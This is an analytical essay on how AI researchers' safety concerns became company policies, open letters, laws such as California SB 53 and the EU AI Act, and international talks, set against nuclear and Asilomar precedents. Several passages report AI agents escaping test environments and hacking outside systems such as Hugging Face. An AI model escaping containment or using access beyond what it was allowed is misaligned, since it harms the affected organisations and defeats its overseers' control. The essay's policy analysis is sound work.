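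The charge has some history. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and got a great deal of publicity. It released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors bought eagerly despite the dire warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One investor told Kennedy that it felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before things got really bad. The warnings may have attracted some buyers, but that doesn't show that Amodei gave them to attract them, and a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks anyway.

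LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because they frighten the public. He believes Amodei is sincere but "deluded", which is a different accusation from Huang's.

The charge is weakest against Hinton and Bengio, who are not selling a chatbot. Hinton left Google partly to speak freely, but he also told Lazarus that he was 75 and finding technical work harder, and that he wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. The charge also doesn't explain why employees would tell a reporter, anonymously, that their companies' best products should not be released.

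Company leaders' requests are probably a better guide to their motives than how frightened they sound. A slowdown or outside audits would cost their companies money. Asking for relief from the law is more suspicious, though it depends on which law. Antitrust law can prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so anyone who wants a joint slowdown has an honest reason to ask for an exemption, even if it might also protect the leading firms. Relief from product liability would be much harder to defend, because liability gives companies a reason to be careful. Huang's motives deserve the same scrutiny, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

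### Can people who keep building mean it?

Huang says it "makes no sense" for people to spread fear about something they are building, and argues that they would stop building it if they believed their own warnings.

More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories argue in an open letter that competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. Huang disagrees and told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody is pushing laboratories to ship untested products. He is right that a company can always refuse to release a product, but its refusal doesn't stop a rival from releasing one. Hinton says that Google had chatbots for a long time and responsibly kept them back until OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft left it with "no choice".

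The atomic scientists show that people can sincerely warn about a technology and keep building it. Szilard tried to keep fission research secret and then helped to start the bomb project, and Sakharov objected to new tests before helping to build the largest bomb ever exploded. So continuing to build AI doesn't prove that a researcher's warnings are insincere, but the reasoning for continuing is easier to criticize. Hinton's normal excuse, put in the present tense, is "If I stop, somebody else will do it." If every laboratory accepts this excuse, none of them will stop, and it is convenient for people who enjoy the work and are well paid for it. Hinton gave Fortune a simpler explanation, saying that short-term profit drives company owners and that developers concentrate on the problem in front of them.

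Hinton has changed his mind about the AI race. In 2023 he saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would not join one. In November 2026 he told Kennedy he was glad Anthropic at least talked about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced it should keep going for fear that China would get there first. He asked whether a worried researcher should join the company that cares most about safety or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

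People who warn about a technology while continuing to build it can make their warnings more believable by giving something up. As an example, Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow time for better security. How much this adds to its credibility depends on the length of the delay and whether competitors use it to catch up.

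## Which AI researchers' concerns have become practice?

AI researchers' concerns have led to conference rules, company policies and a few laws, though companies can still ignore or rewrite most of them.

### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released it in four steps, starting with smaller versions. Its staff chose to do this, and nobody could make other laboratories follow. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original less than three months later. Szilard's attempt to keep fission measurements secret had failed in much the same way in 1939.

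When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private and sold access over the internet. This allowed it to watch for misuse and cut off customers. It could also charge for every use, and it said openly that it wanted the income. Most leading American AI companies now release their best models this way, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the practice also earns them money.

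Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The company made this decision alone and can reverse it without anyone else's agreement. The pause does little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities unless rivals are well behind, and several companies, especially in China, publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

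Rules about release don't cover what happens inside a company. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, so a more cautious release would not have stopped them.

### The conference that asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society, good and bad. Computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues had pushed for this in 2018, proposing that peer reviewers expect researchers to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS had some power to insist on the statements because careers in the field depend on getting papers accepted.

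The organisers rejected only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. Researchers could write that their work had no foreseeable consequences, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper for its statement alone. They later reported that about 9 per cent of submissions had no statement.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were about harm. Carolyn Ashurst and her colleagues collected the statements from all roughly 1,900 accepted papers and concluded that a requirement like this needs clearer guidance and better incentives. That seems right, because a researcher who wrote frankly about a paper's dangers gained nothing by it and might have alarmed a reviewer.

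NeurIPS dropped the statements after one year and replaced them with a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible negative effects. The conference now rejects papers that lack the checklist, but researchers may answer "no" and explain why. ICML, another large conference, began requiring impact statements in 2024 but offers a ready-made one for most papers, which reads in part that the work may have many consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The conferences therefore still ask about harm, but mostly in a form that takes researchers a minute or two to complete. They have also lost much of their influence over the companies that matter most, which announce their leading models on their own websites.

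### What the open letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Bengio and thousands of others signed, but no laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who also signed, launched his own AI company that July. Most signatories had no large training run to give up, whereas the biologists who signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing were among those who would have done the experiments.

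Two months later, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety's single-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio.

About a week after the extinction statement, Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The timing suggests that the statement helped, but in April, before Hinton left Google and the statement came out, the British government had already promised £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The success of ChatGPT and the hope of attracting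 AI companies to London gave the government enough reason to take an interest.

The next major letter was much more demanding. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did clergy, celebrities and politicians from both American parties. No government appears to have adopted such a ban.

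People inside the companies made a more modest request. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the statement, which says that society "may need the option to buy time". Many signatories might disagree about when to use that option.

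In September, more than 100 experts signed another letter asking for independent oversight of the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord repeats part of the experts' request but leaves the companies to check on themselves. The companies probably signed more because of months of safety failures than because of the letters.

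Two weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, said voluntary commitments were not enough. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Developers would at first isolate such systems from outside networks, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents and eventually make it public.

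This is much more practical than the 2023 letters, because an inspector could check whether a system is connected to the internet. LeCun, who blames the incidents on bad engineering, did not sign, although his diagnosis implies a need for better containment. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that Europe's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. No government seems to have started setting up the new body by early December.

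### Promises that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and to pause development and release if those safeguards weren't ready in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

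The policy led to some real changes. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its newest model, including filters that look for dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build better filters than it otherwise would have. Outsiders can't test this claim, but it is plausible because the company had publicly made its next product launch depend on having them.

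In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the promise to pause and separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Issue | Earlier policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, though a footnote allowed exceptions | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | A promise for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
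| Models that can automate AI research | Show that the company has made the risks acceptable | Pursue its own published safety goals |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A public report every three to six months |

An executive said one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave other reasons for easing its restrictions. It had expected clear thresholds, but once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the results showed neither that the models were safe nor that they were dangerous. More powerful models came out before longer laboratory studies could produce results. Anthropic also quoted the RAND research institute as saying that the strongest level of security against theft by governments is "currently not possible"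 for anyone.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. They came to think the change was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have honoured. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

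They are probably right about honesty, but the episode is still a reason to doubt voluntary promises. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had ever stopped a model. The promise was also always weaker than many people believed. From 2024, the footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

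The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mentions updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it means that anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments must first find out what they were at the time.

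Anthropic has kept some of its newer and easier promises. It has published risk reports, and it set a goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Williams and Freund say that the company is "grading its own homework", as it did here by both choosing the goal and judging the result.

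### Can employees raise the alarm?

When companies judge themselves, their employees are often the only people who can tell whether the judgement is honest. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, by threatening to take back shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public without fear of punishment. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it.

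California turned part of this request into law in September 2025. Senate Bill 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest companies to offer an anonymous way to report problems internally. The main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer on another team may have less protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress in May 2025, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

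A law against retaliation doesn't require anyone to heed a warning. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those employees had identified the right risk and told the right people. An outside regulator with the power to act on such a warning might have made a difference, but neither the California law nor the White House accord created one.

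### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is the costliest voluntary step that any leading AI company has taken so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

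In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Nine months later, it voluntarily paused one part of its work. This pause shows that leaders' concerns can change what a company does, but it depends on their judgement. No outsider could have required it or can now extend it.

Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Because its research continued, Anthropic can presumably make up much of the lost time with a better-designed run in January.

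Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since six weeks could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that the delay is only one of several sacrifices and that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

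Anthropic has also made a smaller-sounding commitment that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

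Lifland is more positive about the waiting period. If Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research, he expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that the short wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that the delays are small because companies would keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

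All these figures depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up research, and Lifland says that his are highly uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates, the waiting period he proposed would gain only about four months.

The deeper disagreement is about whether to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because careful developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland's group thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. It takes the technical difficulty more seriously, but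 under its plan the United States would stop first and hope that China negotiates.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Amodei's essay also calls for measures that he thinks voluntary action can't achieve. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. He also wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. In September, Anthropic committed to such evaluators, and it has begun working with them. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hinton called Amodei's September warning sensible. It also reports that Amodei wanted leading companies in democratic countries to agree to limit how fast capabilities advance, and that he conceded they would need antitrust waivers.

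Governments already have institutes that could do some of this testing. Britain and the United States both announced one around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Their staff look for dangerous abilities in new models, often before release, but they mostly depend on companies to give them access. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to tell the government about their safety tests. His administration kept the American institute but removed "safety" from its name and made it focus more on competitiveness.

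The British institute changed "safety" to "security" in its name in the same year. Its access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. According to Reuters, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026. The institute cannot insist on seeing a model, so it has much less power than NIH had over gene splicing, where NIH could withdraw funding.

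The International AI Safety Report is easier to credit to a worried researcher. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with contributions from about a hundred experts and advisers from some thirty countries. It is the nearest thing AI has to the expert communities Haas described, but it differs greatly from them because its mandate is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. This limit probably helped governments that disagree about regulation to support it together, but it also makes the report's influence on any particular decision hard to trace.

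### California's second attempt

California first tried to pass a stronger law. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to include a shutdown mechanism, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while many technology companies and some prominent researchers opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

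A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, the law that protects some whistleblowers. It also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice for AI developers. The claim seems fair, because all three call for the kind of written framework that several companies already had.

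The researchers' concerns shaped the law through what companies were willing to do. The second bill left out the provisions that would have burdened them most. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for OpenAI, reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But the state's attorney general can now sue a company for ignoring its own framework, which nobody could do before.

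### Who should get credit for Europe's AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before Hinton's and Bengio's public warnings, so those warnings can't have caused it. The original proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or recognising faces, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

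European governments began adding such rules in 2022, and negotiators settled most of the details in 2023, when ChatGPT was famous and the warnings were in the news. The researchers may have helped keep those rules in the law when France, Germany and Italy resisted them late in the negotiations. Bengio's influence is clearer in the code of practice, which spells out how developers of the most capable models can meet the law's safety requirements. He chaired one of the groups of independent experts that wrote it. After the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

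The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American measures gives a regulator comparable power over the most capable models.

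The Act's first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If they are right, Virkkunen was too confident when she said the Act could deal with rogue systems, because some of the worst incidents so far happened during testing.

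### Talking to China

Proposals to slow AI development raise the question of what China would do. Chinese and Western scientists have been meeting about this since October 2023, in a series of dialogues similar to the Pugwash conferences. Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, are among the organisers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

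After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote. There is no public evidence yet that the scientists persuaded either leader. The hacks of that summer gave both governments a more immediate reason to want a way to tell each other about accidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not say which. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

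## How far do the earlier cases apply to AI?

AI meets only some of the conditions under which earlier safeguards lasted. In those cases, there was a point of control that somebody was willing to use, violations were easy to spot, an acceptable substitute existed, and following the safeguards did not mean falling behind rivals. Some people doubt that we can learn anything about AI from bombs, bacteria and bird flu, because they differ from it in so many ways.

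### Lessons from the bomb

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed the research that uses nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English and followed up their references. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, and kept 43 that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history. They fall into four groups, which cover the bomb's early years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

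The works on the early years mostly offer warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that a laboratory can't count on leaving its safety work until just before it achieves powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and they expect rivals to reject AI plans that give the same impression. The works on domestic rules are more hopeful. One borrows nuclear power's principle that an operator must show in advance that its risks are below a set level.

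Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most also stress its limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. The existing agency has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

Critics object more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology. A government can give up hydrogen bombs without affecting its hospitals, but it could hardly give up AI. Dangerous AI work is also harder to detect than a bomb programme. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. These objections count heavily against rules for AI in general, but less against rules that cover only the largest training runs.

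Hatz accepts that the differences are real, but argues that an analogy can be useful even if the match isn't close. It can supply concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries don't try to dominate through AI because rivals could sabotage their data centres. It can also show what won't work, and it can make bold ideas respectable, since serious people once proposed handing the world's uranium mines to an international authority.

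She is right that a failed comparison can be instructive, but almost any comparison can supply a concept or a warning, so her argument doesn't show that nuclear history is a better guide than other cases. Her selection also favours authors who found the comparison worth making. RAND compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology. Encryption may be the closest match for AI models that anyone can download. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for years, but the software spread anyway, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

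Several critics seem to exaggerate the difference between today's disagreement about AI and the world's response to Hiroshima, which they describe as united. Most Americans polled in September 1945 opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and many officials wanted to keep the American monopoly.

### Asilomar as a success story

The other precedent often cited is the biologists' pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference that followed. Fountain (2026) asks in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow a similar approach, and describes their difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

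Academic papers often overstate what Asilomar achieved. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that the measures "proved effective" and that the moratorium "has been universally observed". But the moratorium lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. It also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

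Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, credits the biologists' controls with decades of research "without a single documented public health incident", citing a 2008 article by Paul Berg. That record may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence that the controls worked. In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues "overestimated the risks", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. If the experiments were nearly harmless, there would have been few accidents with or without the rules. By 1980 NIH had also moved most of the work to its lowest containment level, so the rules were light for most of those decades. Abiri's other point, that strict early controls did not stop the science from flourishing, is sounder.

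*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, cites Asilomar and the bird flu dispute as examples of self-regulation in which scientists restricted the spread of dangerous knowledge. Neither case fits that description well. The 1974 letter asked biologists to put off experiments, not to withhold papers. In the flu dispute, a government board asked for cuts to two papers, then relented, and both appeared in full.

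Other writers doubt that Asilomar is a good model even for biology. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports Shobita Parthasarathy's view that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider the public's concerns. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that this kind of self-government protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually led to distrust. Green thinks technology companies are repeating the biologists' approach by treating moral questions as technical ones, which lets the companies keep the authority to answer them.

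In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had also met. It produced a set of principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. *Getting democracy wrong* notes how many wealthy and powerful people signed them. NIH had made following the biologists' rules a condition of its funding, but no funder did the same with the AI principles.

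### Money and chips

NIH had that power because it paid for most gene-splicing research. The leading AI companies depend on private investment and sales, so no public agency can use funding to set terms for them. Investors could, but they mostly want growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to AI. Governments therefore also have a reason to avoid a slowdown, since a fall in those shares would hurt many savers.

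Advanced chips are the most promising point of control. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Tomašev and colleagues call control of computing power the most robust basis for regulation, because people can easily copy algorithms and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run and check compliance by tracking chips.

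Chips would still be harder to control than uranium. In a work that Hatz reviews, Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips but point out that they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that a trained model can spread once someone releases it. Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so any cap on computing power would have to fall over time. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic, arguing that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than it was with past nuclear treaties if governments prepare the methods early and concentrate on chips.

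The United States now uses its control over chips mainly to stay ahead of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Amodei described selling such chips to China as "a bit like selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues instead that the rivalry has many losers and no winners.

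Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on the models. This suggests that restricting chips slows a rival less than one might hope. And if Boudreaux and colleagues are right about the Baruch Plan, controls designed to keep China behind will make it less likely to agree to shared controls. A government can withhold chips, but none appears to make access to them depend on safety.

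### A few leaders, many followers and one large rivalry

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which should make agreement easier, as it did among the makers of CFCs. But StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. If the leading American companies held back a dangerous ability, people might still be able to download a model with a similar one within about a year, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A year's delay could still be valuable if others used it to fix the software flaws that such models can find.

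Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all would be safer if they all slowed down.

Abiri thinks that countries gain much less from racing than they suppose. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead may win a lead of only months. That is a good reason not to scrap rules to gain speed, but it is less reassuring for a country that is considering slowing down, because it could quickly lose such a small lead.

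The ozone treaty dealt with rivalry partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also covers, would similarly deny essential supplies to countries that did not take part. Its members would also regulate their own most advanced AI and share the benefits widely. But China makes its own chips, and the threat would weaken as they improved.

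If companies stopped training stronger models, users would find a substitute more easily than the companies would. Users could keep using today's models, as the 2025 treaty proposal intends, but a company that had raised money on the promise of much better AI would have trouble justifying its valuation. Patients might also be worse off. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so he would presumably expect a long halt to lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

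### Disagreement and accidents

Experts are most useful to governments when they broadly agree, but AI researchers do not. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academics have been wary of predictions since earlier generations promised too much, and researchers can now name very few tasks they are sure AI won't soon manage. But people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

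A minister who asks how likely a catastrophe is will therefore hear answers ranging from almost zero to near certainty. This disagreement may not matter for some purposes. Yann LeCun blames the July hacks on badly built test environments, Jensen Huang supports outside auditors, and Geoffrey Hinton fears extinction, but all three have reason to want better containment. The nuclear experts Adler studied also belonged to rival factions, yet they spread the idea of arms control.

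No AI accident has yet moved governments as far as the Bikini test or the Salisbury poisonings did. The July hacks have probably come closest. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The headline of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) connected the employees' petition with the hacks. Washington's main responses were an unenforceable accord and a dialogue with China. The hacks apparently hurt nobody physically, and most of the public could not see any damage.

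A deadlier accident might well lead to a binding law, but waiting for such an accident would be reckless because Hinton and Bengio most fear one that people could not recover from.

### Three in a million

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the Chicago laboratory. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that ignition had always been "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set this limit, since he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it, but that is rather thin evidence.

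Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying a probability of extinction by the number of people alive gives the expected number of deaths, the kind of average that Lipsitch calculated for laboratory pandemics.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, 1945 (2.3 billion people) | Expected deaths, today (about 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, 3 in a million | 6,900 | 24,000 |
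| Hinton's lower figure, 10 per cent | 230 million | 800 million |
| Hinton's higher figure, 20 per cent | 460 million | 1.6 billion |

Hinton's figures are about 33,000 to 67,000 times as high as Compton's, but they describe different things. Compton's figure is reportedly the highest risk at which he would have gone ahead. Hinton's is a personal estimate of how large the risk is, and he plainly doesn't find it acceptable. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI researchers accept that much more risk than the bomb's makers did. If Hinton meant the collapse of society rather than extinction, the table overstates the deaths.

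A fairer comparison would use an AI researcher's own limit, but few have given one. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his "might be as high as" 2 per cent if, in return, people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is about 6,700 times Compton's limit, and with 8 billion people alive it would mean 160 million expected deaths.

Compton reportedly set his limit while fearing a German bomb. He told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. People who argue that America must build powerful AI before China rarely say what risk would make them stop. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Amodei gives no number. He would have trouble choosing one, because AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk,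 whereas the bomb's physicists could calculate theirs from known physics.

### What would make concern more likely to become practice?

In 2000, the physicist Adrian Kent proposed that experts agree on an acceptable risk before anyone takes it. Colleagues had assessed whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, and one team put the chance at no more than two in a hundred million and called that safe. With about 6 billion people alive, that chance meant up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent pointed out that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in the project to join the debate well in advance. An AI company would find it harder to adjust a limit set this way after seeing its own results. But a limit does little good if nobody can measure the risk, and Anthropic found its own tests of biological danger inconclusive.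 A more practical start would be a limit on something evaluators can count, such as how often a model tries to escape its test environment.

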